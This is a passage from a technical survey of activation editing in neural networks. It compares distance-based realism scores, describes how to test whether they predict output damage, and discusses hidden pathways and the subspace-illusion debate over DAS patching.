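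A version of Mahalanobis distance was the best of 21 detectors, or within 2.3 percentage points of the best, on every network tested with the mislabelled ImageNet images of Rozumnyi and colleagues. Another version of Mahalanobis distance, in the tables of *RankOOD* (2025), accepted 95.9 per cent of foreign images from CIFAR-10 and 2.8 per cent of those from MNIST, while softmax accepted between 57 and 59 per cent of each. *CORE* (2026) reports that detectors based on activations varied more between convolutional networks and transformers than other detectors did. In *MOOD* (2026), every detector trained without foreign examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance on predictions of material properties.

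Like the earlier tests on unfamiliar inputs, these rankings don't show which score is best for edits. The scores' blind spots carry over to edits because they follow from the formulas. For example, adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, whether a photograph or a steering vector caused the shift. Only tests on edits can show how often edits fall into each blind spot.

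### Distances between whole sets

Many studies report a single distance between a set of edited activations and a set of natural ones. The earth mover's distance pairs each edited activation $\hat h$ with a different natural activation $h$ so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_i-\hat h_{\pi(i)}\big\rVert,$$

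where $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings of two sets of size $N$. Because each natural activation belongs to only one pair, this distance, unlike the average nearest-neighbour distance, reveals when a method makes activations too alike.

The Fréchet distance compares only the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets, $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert\mu_p-\mu_q\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q-2\big(\Sigma_q^{1/2}\Sigma_p\Sigma_q^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

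It is zero between two separate clusters and a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance, so it can't detect edits that fill the gap between clusters without changing the mean or covariance.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel $k$, a function that measures the similarity of two activations:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

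Here $x$ and $x'$ are natural activations and $y$ and $y'$ are edited ones. If the two sets differ, activations tend to be more similar within a set than between sets. For suitable kernels, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical, as *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes. A common kernel is $k(x,y)=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) sets $\gamma$ from the median distance between points, then tests for significance by shuffling the set labels many times and checking how often the distance between the shuffled sets is at least as large as the original.

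The guarantee is weaker in practice. When distances concentrate in high dimensions and $1/\gamma$ is set to the median squared distance, $k$ is close to a linear function of squared distance. MMD² is then nearly proportional to $\lVert\mu_p-\mu_q\rVert^2$, so it mostly measures the difference between the means.

### Why an average can hide extreme edits

Two editing methods can have the same earth mover's distance from natural activations even though one may do much more harm. Suppose one method moves every activation by 0.2 standard deviations along one component, while another moves 1 per cent of activations by 20 standard deviations along it and leaves the rest alone. The distance is 0.2 standard deviations for both, but the first method is probably harmless and the second may ruin one output in 100.

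The Fréchet distance does separate the two methods, at 0.04 and 1.55, because the rare large moves inflate the variance. A classifier can't exceed 50.5 per cent accuracy on the second method, and reliably distinguishing that from chance takes about 62,000 test activations. Studies that report a distance between sets should therefore also report the upper percentiles of a score for individual activations.

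### The natural baseline and sample size

In high dimensions, the distance between two natural samples, which serves as the baseline, can be far larger than the increase an edit causes. For two samples of 1,000 standard Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions, the earth mover's distance is about 88. Moving every activation in one sample by 10 units in the same direction raises this distance by only about 0.6, although the true distance between the two distributions is now 10.

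The comparison can reverse if the natural set contains the original versions of the edited activations. As with nearest-neighbour distance, the result then can't exceed the length of the edit, here 10, so the edited set looks far closer to the natural set than a fresh natural sample does.

Fréchet distance has a similar bias. For two samples of $n$ standard Gaussian activations in $D$ dimensions, the baseline distance is roughly $D^2/(2n)$ when $n$ is much larger than $D$. This is about 170 for 50,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, and halving the sample size doubles it. An edited set's distance is therefore comparable only with a natural baseline measured at the same sample size.

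*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* compares steered activations with natural ones from concise reasoning. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the Fréchet distance was 8,227 before steering, 4,640 after adding a fixed vector and 690 after applying a trained flow model. The order was the same in two larger models and with kernel distances. This makes sense, because a fixed vector can correct the mean but not the covariance. But the paper gives no distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline, so we can't tell whether 690 is nearly perfect or still far off. The activations also came from the same collection of problems as the flow model's training data, so the distance on new problems could be larger.

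### A survey of three editing methods

Grant and colleagues did include a natural baseline when they measured three common kinds of edit in language models.

| Edit | Model and layer | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average over all layers | 100 contexts at 4 token positions, per layer |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 |
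| DAS | A 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, at the layer used in an earlier DAS study | 1,000 |

For each edited activation, they identified the natural activation it was meant to approximate. With SAEs, for example, this was the activation being reconstructed. They measured the earth mover's distance from a natural sample to the edited activations, then from the same sample to these natural counterparts. The second distance is a good baseline because both comparisons involve the same intended content and the same number of activations. For all three methods, the distance to the edited activations was larger than this baseline.

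The result shows that such departures are common, but it can't be used to rank the methods, because they differ in model, layer, sample size and task. Grant and colleagues stress that the result doesn't invalidate the methods or the conclusions drawn from them. The distances also need careful interpretation, because the paper's formula averages plain distances, while the reported software setting ($p=2$) normally uses half the squared distance, which gives large moves much more weight.

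For mean-difference patching, they plotted layer 10 because it had the lowest earth mover's distance, but they note that this distance did not necessarily match how far apart the edited and natural activations looked in the plots. Each plot shows only the first two principal components of the combined activations, whereas the distance covers every dimension, so a gap visible in a plot can contribute little to the distance.

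In the DAS experiment, a small penalty for distance from the matched targets described earlier lowered the earth mover's distance without making the edits noticeably less successful. At least part of the original departure was therefore unnecessary for the edits to work.

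## Testing whether a score predicts damage to the output

Some of the departure in DAS edits was avoidable, but it may have been harmless. To find out, a researcher has to score many edits, record what the network does after each one and measure how well the scores predict the results.

### Choosing what counts as damage

Task error is the most direct measure of damage from a concept edit. The editor supplies the true value of a concept, and the edit did damage if the network's prediction was right before it and wrong after. A related check is whether the edit changes outputs it shouldn't affect. For example, correcting the value of the fracture concept for a chest X-ray shouldn't change the predicted chance of fluid in the lungs.

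KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{\hat p(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of answer $t$ before the edit and $\hat p(t)$ the probability after it. However, a successful edit is supposed to change the output. Patching in a whole activation from another prompt can give a large KL divergence even though the patched activation is perfectly natural. KL divergence from the unedited output therefore measures damage only when the output should stay the same. Otherwise, $p$ should come from a natural input that has the intended concept values.

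Researchers usually measure damage to open-ended text by perplexity and by coherence as rated by another language model. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used both, along with several other measures. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty while its system prompt told it to deceive. One method added a fixed vector at every token, and two others steered only the tokens that a classifier placed on the dishonest side. All three scored about 87 to 89 out of 100 for coherence on this task. But across the study's tests, the fixed vector harmed general capabilities the most, and in long conversations it made the model repeat itself much more.

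Coherence scores alone would not have shown these differences. The scores were similar partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90 per cent of the unsteered model's coherence. Perplexity can also fail to reveal repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

Damage may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended their toy network with a third class, C, and a context value that is added at a later layer. After one edit towards class A, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With natural activations, it answers C only above 1.25. A test at 0.5 would miss this difference. None of these outcomes shows whether the network reached a right answer through a planted pathway.

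Edits that are too weak need a separate label. An edit that changes almost nothing keeps the activation natural but fails to produce the intended behaviour, so a realism score shouldn't predict this failure. Counting it as damage would make a good score look like a poor predictor.

### Running the test

The test has five steps:

1. Choose inputs that are not in the reference set. Make several types of edit, such as steering vectors, patches and probe-guided edits, each at several strengths.
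2. Compute every realism score on each edited activation, then run the downstream layers and record the outcome.
3. Rank the edits by score and by damage, and compute Spearman's rank correlation,
$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$
where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of edit $i$ and $n$ is the number of edits. (This form assumes no ties.)
4. Decide how much damage matters, and compute the AUROC of the score for separating damaged from undamaged outputs.
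5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at each fixed strength, and on types of edit that played no part in choosing the score's settings.

Rank correlation measures whether damage rises with the score, without assuming that it rises in proportion. Testing on held-out types of edit matters because settings such as the number of neighbours or principal components can be tuned to suit one type. This check is most important for trained detectors, which often fail on edits made in a new way.

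If score and damage are unrelated, their rank correlation across $n$ edits still varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.19 for 30 edits and 0.03 for 1,000. But 1,000 edits spread over 50 prompts contain less information than 1,000 edits to 1,000 different prompts, so confidence intervals should come from resampling prompts, keeping each prompt's edits together.

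### How edit strength can create a correlation

Strong edits tend to move activations further from the natural ones and to damage the output more. The table uses invented numbers for 12 edits to show how this can mislead. Each cell gives the realism score, then the loss of coherence in points.

| Strength (invented data) | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Edit 4 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
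| 1 | 10 / 2 | 11 / 4 | 12 / 1 | 13 / 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 / 12 | 21 / 14 | 22 / 11 | 23 / 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 / 32 | 41 / 34 | 42 / 31 | 43 / 33 | 0 |

Over all 12 edits, the rank correlation between the score and damage is 0.90. Counting a loss of more than 20 points as damage, the score has an AUROC of 1. But the strength setting also has an AUROC of 1, and among edits of equal strength the score does not help predict damage.

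Most distance scores are prone to measuring steering strength. In the quadratic behind In-Distribution Steering, for example, the squared-strength term dominates when steering is strong, so Mahalanobis distance mostly measures strength, whatever the original activation was.

Holding strength fixed can also hide a real effect. If strong edits do damage *because* they leave the natural region, comparing only edits of equal strength removes part of the relation we want to measure. It is best to report the correlation both overall and at fixed strength. If it is high overall but absent at fixed strength, the score may measure the cause of the damage, but it predicts damage no better than the strength setting does.

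### Three baselines to beat

The simplest baseline is the length of the edit, which is the Euclidean distance between the original and edited activations. It requires no reference set or fitted model, so a realism score is worth computing only if it predicts damage better than edit length does.

Random directions of the same length test whether the direction of an edit matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, give a careful way to match lengths. They rotate an activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$:

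$$a(\alpha)=\cos(\alpha)\,a+\sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert},$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$. The activation keeps its length and moves by $2\lVert a\rVert\sin(\alpha/2)$ whatever the direction, so edits at the same angle have the same size in both senses.

Uniformly random directions can be too lenient a comparison, as they were for SAE errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore also average 30 differences between randomly paired natural activations. The resulting direction has no intended meaning but reflects the shape of the natural distribution. A useful realism score should predict which of several equally long edits will do the most damage to the output.

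Probe-guided edits need a third baseline, the probe loss, which is already available from the search. If the loss is still high after the search, the activation doesn't carry the requested concept value, and the prediction may stay wrong for that reason alone. A very low loss can mean that the search pushed the activation too far.

A simple classifier can combine the baselines by predicting damage from edit length and probe loss. A second classifier also uses the realism score, and the difference in AUROC between the two on held-out types of edit measures what the score adds.

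### Divergence and accuracy in synthetic networks

Grant and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that divergence predicts poor results. They generated vectors with two dimensions of class information and 16 of noise, and divided eight classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one. For each group, they trained a small network to classify the vectors and a DAS alignment to find the two relevant dimensions. They tested each alignment on the other group. They measured accuracy as the share of edits after which the network gave the answer the hypothesis predicted.

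The 30 training runs covered two groups, five random seeds and three training objectives. One objective used only the network's output, one used only the matched natural targets described earlier, and one used both. The earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations on the training classes explained 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the held-out classes. Each 0.1 increase in distance was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 3.4 percentage points.

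This relation is strong, but each data point is a whole trained alignment, so it doesn't show that a score can identify the bad edits within a run. Distance was also the only predictor. The three objectives may differ in accuracy for reasons other than realism, and those differences could produce a correlation, as strength does in the invented table. Checking the relation within each objective would leave only ten runs per group.

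A few runs may also have a large influence on the result. The regression's errors have a skewness of −2.2 and a kurtosis of 10.7, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution, so some runs had much lower accuracy than the fitted line predicts. Grant and colleagues plotted several other scores, including nearest-neighbour distance, local PCA distance and kernel density, to show that edited activations diverge, but they didn't test whether those scores predict accuracy.

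### Damage as a function of steering strength

*Why Steering Works* offers a formula for how output quality falls as steering gets stronger. For each question, the researchers prepared two answers, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. They defined utility as the total probability the model gives to the pair, expressed as log-odds. The formula for utility at strength $m$ is

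$$\beta\left(1+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}+b.$$

Here $m_0$ is the strength at which the activation is supposed to be closest to the manifold, and $L$ and $p$ control how quickly validity falls on either side. Each curve has eight adjustable numbers, including separate values of $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ for positive and negative strengths.

The curves fit well on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with an average $R^2$ over three datasets of 0.98 or 0.99 for every editing method. A similar formula for preference, the model's leaning towards the concept, had averages between 0.94 and 0.99.

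But the researchers assumed the distance to the manifold and never measured it. The horizontal axis is steering strength. A flexible curve that peaks near zero and levels off on both sides would fit these data whether or not utility fell because activations left the manifold, so the good fit is weak evidence for that explanation.

The results also show that edit size can be a strong baseline. The researchers fitted curves to training questions and applied them unchanged to test questions. For steering vectors, the utility curves had an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases. Strength alone therefore predicted the average fall in utility almost perfectly, so a realism score could add little to that prediction. It could still help to predict which individual outputs will fail.

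Preference curves transferred less reliably. With steering vectors, $R^2$ ranged from −0.14 to 0.99. A negative value means predicting the average would have been more accurate. For edits to the model's weights, $R^2$ fell as low as −12. Some of these failures may be due to small samples, since the worst came from a benchmark with eight test questions per concept.

### Predicting outcomes from early activations

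Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, studied individual outputs, and on a much larger scale. They steered three small language models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, with two kinds of steering vector and many strengths, producing 1.4 million texts. A language model labelled each text as under-steered (concept missing), successful or over-steered (incoherent). Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

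Averaged over all strengths, only 11 to 23 per cent of texts succeeded, depending on the model and type of vector. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, and the best strength varied widely between concepts.

The researchers then tried to predict the label from the first six generated tokens. They ran the model over the same tokens with and without steering and compared the hidden states at several layers. The features included the distance and angle between each pair of hidden states, and how closely the shift followed the steering vector. A set of decision trees predicted the label from these features, the steering strength and the vector's length.

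On 30 concepts absent from training, the classifier's macro-F1 was between 0.65 and 0.72. This measure averages performance over the three labels, so a classifier can't do well by always choosing the most common one. The classifier recognised over-steering most easily, finding 87 to 93 per cent of cases, but it often mistook successful steering for under-steering.

Fan and colleagues also tested how well edit size alone predicts the outcome. On unseen concepts, predictions based only on strength and vector length had a macro-F1 between 0.50 and 0.64. Adding the hidden-state features raised it by 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and type of vector, so early activations contain information about the outcome that edit size does not. The advantage was less consistent on familiar concepts, and in one of six cases edit size alone did slightly better.

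This is good evidence that internal measurements can predict over-steering, but it isn't evidence for a realism score. The features compare steered hidden states with unsteered ones on the same text, not with a reference set of natural activations. The direction of the shift contributed more to the predictions than its length did. The steered model generated the six tokens itself, so the hidden states may partly reflect text that is already degrading.

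The prediction is still useful in practice. Fan and colleagues used it to rank candidate strengths for each prompt and concept, then generated full texts for at most the top 20. This method found a successful strength about 98 per cent as often as trying every candidate, while generating only about 11 per cent as many tokens.

Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbour distance could be added to the same feature set. Any improvement in prediction on unseen concepts would show how much comparing edited states with natural activations adds to edit size and the features Fan and colleagues already use.

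### Straight and curved paths

A comparison of two routes between the same endpoints gives some control over edit size. Wurgaft and colleagues extended their weekday comparison, between straight paths and a curve fitted to natural activations, to months, letters and ages. At 50 points on each path, they measured how far the output distribution was from a second curve, fitted to the model's natural outputs. They used the Bhattacharyya distance,

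$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table gives the total over each path, averaged over pairs of endpoints.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Outputs on the straight path were about 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as those on the curved path. Distance from the start of the path is unlikely to explain this. On a circle of radius $r$, the midpoint of the straight line between opposite points is $r$ from the start, while the midpoint of the arc is $1.41r$ away. Moving to the arc's midpoint is the longer edit but gives the more natural output, so edit length would rank the two in the wrong order.

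The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting with a path along the natural output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the fitted activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. The search was restricted to 32 principal components, so it couldn't find unnatural activations outside those components that give equally natural outputs.

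Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar effect on an output that the edit should not have changed. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. They then tried to raise the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering along a straight line and steering along a fitted curve both reached the right mean, so checking the mean alone would not have shown a problem. But straight-line steering made the distribution much too wide, whereas steering along the curve kept the width close to its target.

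In both studies, leaving the region of natural activations was associated with unnatural outputs. But the researchers compared types of path instead of scoring each activation and correlating the score with damage to the output. Their tasks also use concepts with an obvious order, such as days or numbers, which makes a curve easy to fit. For most concepts that people want to edit, nobody knows the right curve in advance.

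### Activation plateaus and sharp borders

Damage to the output may not increase steadily with distance, even when the distance is measured accurately. Natural activations in GPT-2 and many other language models lie within regions called activation plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output. The output can change abruptly at the edge of a plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped these plateaus by changing the last token's activation after the first layer. They moved it in 50 steps from one prompt's natural activation to another's and measured how far the final layer's activation moved. When the two prompts called for different continuations, the final activation hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then hardly changed again. For very similar prompts, it changed at a steady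 rate.

The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps became sharper as training progressed and were sharper in larger models, while the outputs of untrained models changed almost linearly. At the seventh layer of one model, the jump was smoother but still visible. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, however, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with their rotation method.

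When the border between two regions is sharp, the output can change greatly between edits with nearly equal scores if they fall on opposite sides, and barely change between edits with very different scores if they fall on the same side. A straight line would then fit the relationship between score and damage poorly, even if the right cut-off separated harmless edits from harmful ones. AUROC is more informative here, and a plot of damage against score should accompany it. Crossing a border isn't damage in itself, because activations on the other side may be normal for the behaviour the editor wants.

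Sharp borders are compatible with the smooth curves in *Why Steering Works*. If each input crosses the border at a different steering strength, the average over many inputs can fall gradually even though each output changes abruptly.

### Unequal sensitivity to direction

Networks also respond more to some directions than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the network. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect first passed a threshold. They compared random directions with candidate feature directions, such as the average difference in activations between sentences about men and otherwise identical sentences about women.

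They then tested mixtures of two directions. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the threshold angles for the two directions alone, and $\varphi$ sets the mixture, the threshold angle $\alpha$ approximately satisfies

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1.$$

With $p=2$, neither direction is special. With $p>2$, the network is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them. The researchers found $p$ of about 2 for random directions and principal components, and about 2.3 for concept directions across six models. The difference is consistent, but its effect is small. If the network is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture at $p=2.3$ has to go only about 5 per cent further than a pure direction to cross the threshold.

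Differences between individual directions can be much larger. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the effect as KL divergence, edits along the most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of edits along the least responsive ones. Edits of equal length can therefore change the output by very different amounts, and a score that depends only on natural activations may not predict which edits change it most.

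An edit's score alone doesn't determine its effect on the output. In the running example, where the network has logits $h_1+h_2$ and $-(h_1+h_2)$, edit B gives the same output as the mean activation despite its squared Mahalanobis distance of 20. If the logits were instead $h_1-h_2$ and $-(h_1-h_2)$, the mean would still give even odds, but B would give the first answer a probability of 0.98. B's score would still be 20, because changing the downstream layers doesn't change the reference activations.

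Grant and colleagues describe B's position in the first network in terms of the null space, the set of changes that a layer ignores. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$, and adding $v$ does nothing however long it is. They propose a way to test for this directly:

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that lie closest to the edited one, and fit a local subspace to them.
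2. Subtract from the edited activation its projection onto that subspace. The remainder $v$ is the unnatural part of the edit.
3. Add $v$ to many natural activations and record the largest change in the output.
4. Call the departure harmless if this change stays below a chosen tolerance.

This procedure measures the departure's effect, so it can correctly identify B as harmless in the first network and harmful in the second. It can still miss effects that appear only in contexts outside the test set, and it requires running all the downstream layers for every natural activation tested. The result can be used alongside the distance scores as another predictor of damage.

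### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, reconstruction error, density models and trained detectors on the same concept-edited classifier. Two results from earlier sections suggest a link between realism and output quality. Steering worked better when Vogels and colleagues capped the Mahalanobis distance, and text became more fluent when Luo and colleagues repaired activations with a diffusion model. But both procedures also change the size of the edit, so they don't isolate the effect of realism.

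The classifiers of Laguna and colleagues would suit the comparison because the edited layer is small, so fitting every score takes little compute, and the true concept values are available. A researcher could make probe-guided edits at the same five values of $\lambda$, correct different numbers of concepts and record which predictions become wrong. Edits made with cosine distance, steering vectors and patches could serve as held-out types. The researcher could then test, at each edit length, whether any score identifies the predictions that became wrong better than probe loss does.

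## Detecting right answers reached by the wrong mechanism

An edit can produce the right output and still mislead researchers about how the model works. Suppose a researcher patches one direction in a language model, sees the answer change as predicted, and concludes that the model stores a concept along that direction. If the patch worked by triggering computation that never runs on natural inputs, that conclusion is wrong. Task error and coherence scores would not reveal the mistake, because the output is what the researcher wanted.

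### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural activations harmless if it doesn't change what the later layers compute. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit.

Departures outside the null space can also be harmless in this sense. In the running example, suppose the later layers use only the sign of each concept. Patching the second coordinate of $(0.1, 0.1)$ into $(2, 2)$ gives $(2, 0.1)$. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 19, far above the cut-off of 5.99, but both signs are still positive, so the output does not change.

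Whether a departure does harm also depends on what the researcher claims. A null-space departure can't affect a claim about the layer's output. But it can mislead someone studying a single weight, because it changes the individual products of weights and coordinates, even though those changes cancel in the sum. Hidden pathways undermine the claim that the network normally uses the patched subspace. But as Liu and Chen point out, they may not matter to someone who claims only that editing the subspace is enough to control the output.

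### A worked example with a silent unit

The toy network of Grant and colleagues, introduced earlier, has three ReLU units and answers A if their outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the class-B mean from the class-A mean gives the steering vector $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to each class-B activation gives the two edited cases in the table.

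| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Case 2, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Either case after projection: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

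Both edits change the answer to A. In case 1, the whole sum comes from unit 3, which is off for every natural activation, so the edit succeeds through a hidden pathway. In case 2, unit 3 stays off and the sum comes from unit 1, which has exactly the value it has for a natural class-A activation.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the convex hull of the natural class-A activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In this network the hull is the line segment between the two class-A points, and both edited activations project to its midpoint. The answer then returns to B, and the researchers take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural region. But the projection also removes the effect in case 2, where the silent unit played no part. The network doesn't classify the midpoint as A, so any edit that projects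 there would lose its effect. Losing the answer after projection therefore doesn't by itself show that an edit used a hidden pathway.

Case 2 is also partly unnatural. Unit 1's output looks ordinary, but it comes from an unusual combination of inputs. The unit passes its threshold only because the fourth coordinate is 0.5, and that coordinate is 0 in both natural class-A activations.

The null-space test described in the previous section, which Grant and colleagues call Algorithm 1, also has trouble with this pair. The part of the edit that lies off the class-A line is $(0, 0, 0, -0.5)$ in case 1 and $(0, 0, 0, 0.5)$ in case 2. Adding these vectors to the four natural activations changes the sum by at most 0.5 in case 1 and 0.25 in case 2. A tolerance between those two numbers would label only case 1 harmful, and a smaller one would label both harmful. Counting changed answers instead reverses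 the ranking, because adding the case 2 vector turns the natural class-B activation $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ into an A, while adding the case 1 vector changes no answers.

The *reward-lens* library classifies flagged patches as harmful by the size of their effect, using a threshold of 10 per cent of the original difference in output. It reports the share of components without a harmful patch as a reliability score and warns the user when this falls below 0.7. However, a patch that works through the network's normal mechanism should also have a large effect, so the rule can't tell right mechanisms from wrong ones.

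### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a single direction can create a hidden pathway. If $h_s$ is the activation on the source prompt, $h_t$ the activation on the target prompt and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$\hat h = h_t + \big(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_t\big)\,v.$$

For the patch to change the answer, the two prompts' activations must differ along $v$, and movement along $v$ must affect the output. These properties can come from two unrelated directions. The activations differ along the first, but movement along it doesn't affect the output, so it is called disconnected. The second is called dormant because movement along it could change the output, but activations on natural inputs hardly vary along it. If $v$ is the sum of the two, the difference along the disconnected direction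 determines how far the patch moves the activation along the dormant one.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. With a target input of $x = 1$ and a source input of $x = 5$, patching the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Someone who looked only at the output could conclude that the network stores $x$ along that direction.

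Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name, and had identified the attention heads that write and read this information. Between these heads is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It computes 3,072 hidden units and multiplies them by a matrix to get an output with 768 coordinates, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions in the space of hidden units have no effect on the output. The earlier research had found no significant role for this MLP in the task.

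Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for name position among the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream, the running total that every component reads from and adds to. To test each direction, they removed the part that later computation ignores and patched along the rest. For the residual stream, they removed the part ignored by the three main heads that read the signal. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed on average. Figures above 100 per cent mean that the preference reversed.

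| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the ignored part of the direction, and replacing all the hidden units at once slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part made little difference. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Whether such a direction exists therefore depends more on where the MLP sits in the network than on what it has learned.

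They expect the same thing in any MLP between two components that exchange information through the residual stream. The MLP's output matrix can write in almost any direction, so a dormant direction is available. Its hidden units also reflect whatever information is in the residual stream, and the many ignored directions are likely to preserve some of it. They recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream and checking the mechanism as well as the output.

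### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are common but consider them an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

Their main objection is that removing the ignored part can also make a good direction fail. In the copying network, the third unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into an ignored part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and an effective part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the effective part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 80 per cent of the effect disappears.

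This result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, but the effective part of the vector has a length of 0.45. When that part is rescaled to length 1, the output reaches 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling, which the original code did, would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss.

Even with rescaling, however, the test can't distinguish the illusory direction from the genuine one in this network, because only one direction affects the output. The effective parts of both lie along that direction, so after rescaling both give an output of 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20 per cent. The output matrix in GPT-2 small can have up to 768 directions that affect the output, so the test can be informative there.

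Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction changes only 4 per cent of answers, which they take as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing nearly half the preference for the correct name through one component is substantial, because several components normally share the signal. Wu and colleagues note that this preference can halve without changing an answer, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

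A second experiment provides weaker evidence. Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed a remembered fact, such as the city of a landmark, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may fit only that pair and may not reflect how the model recalls facts.

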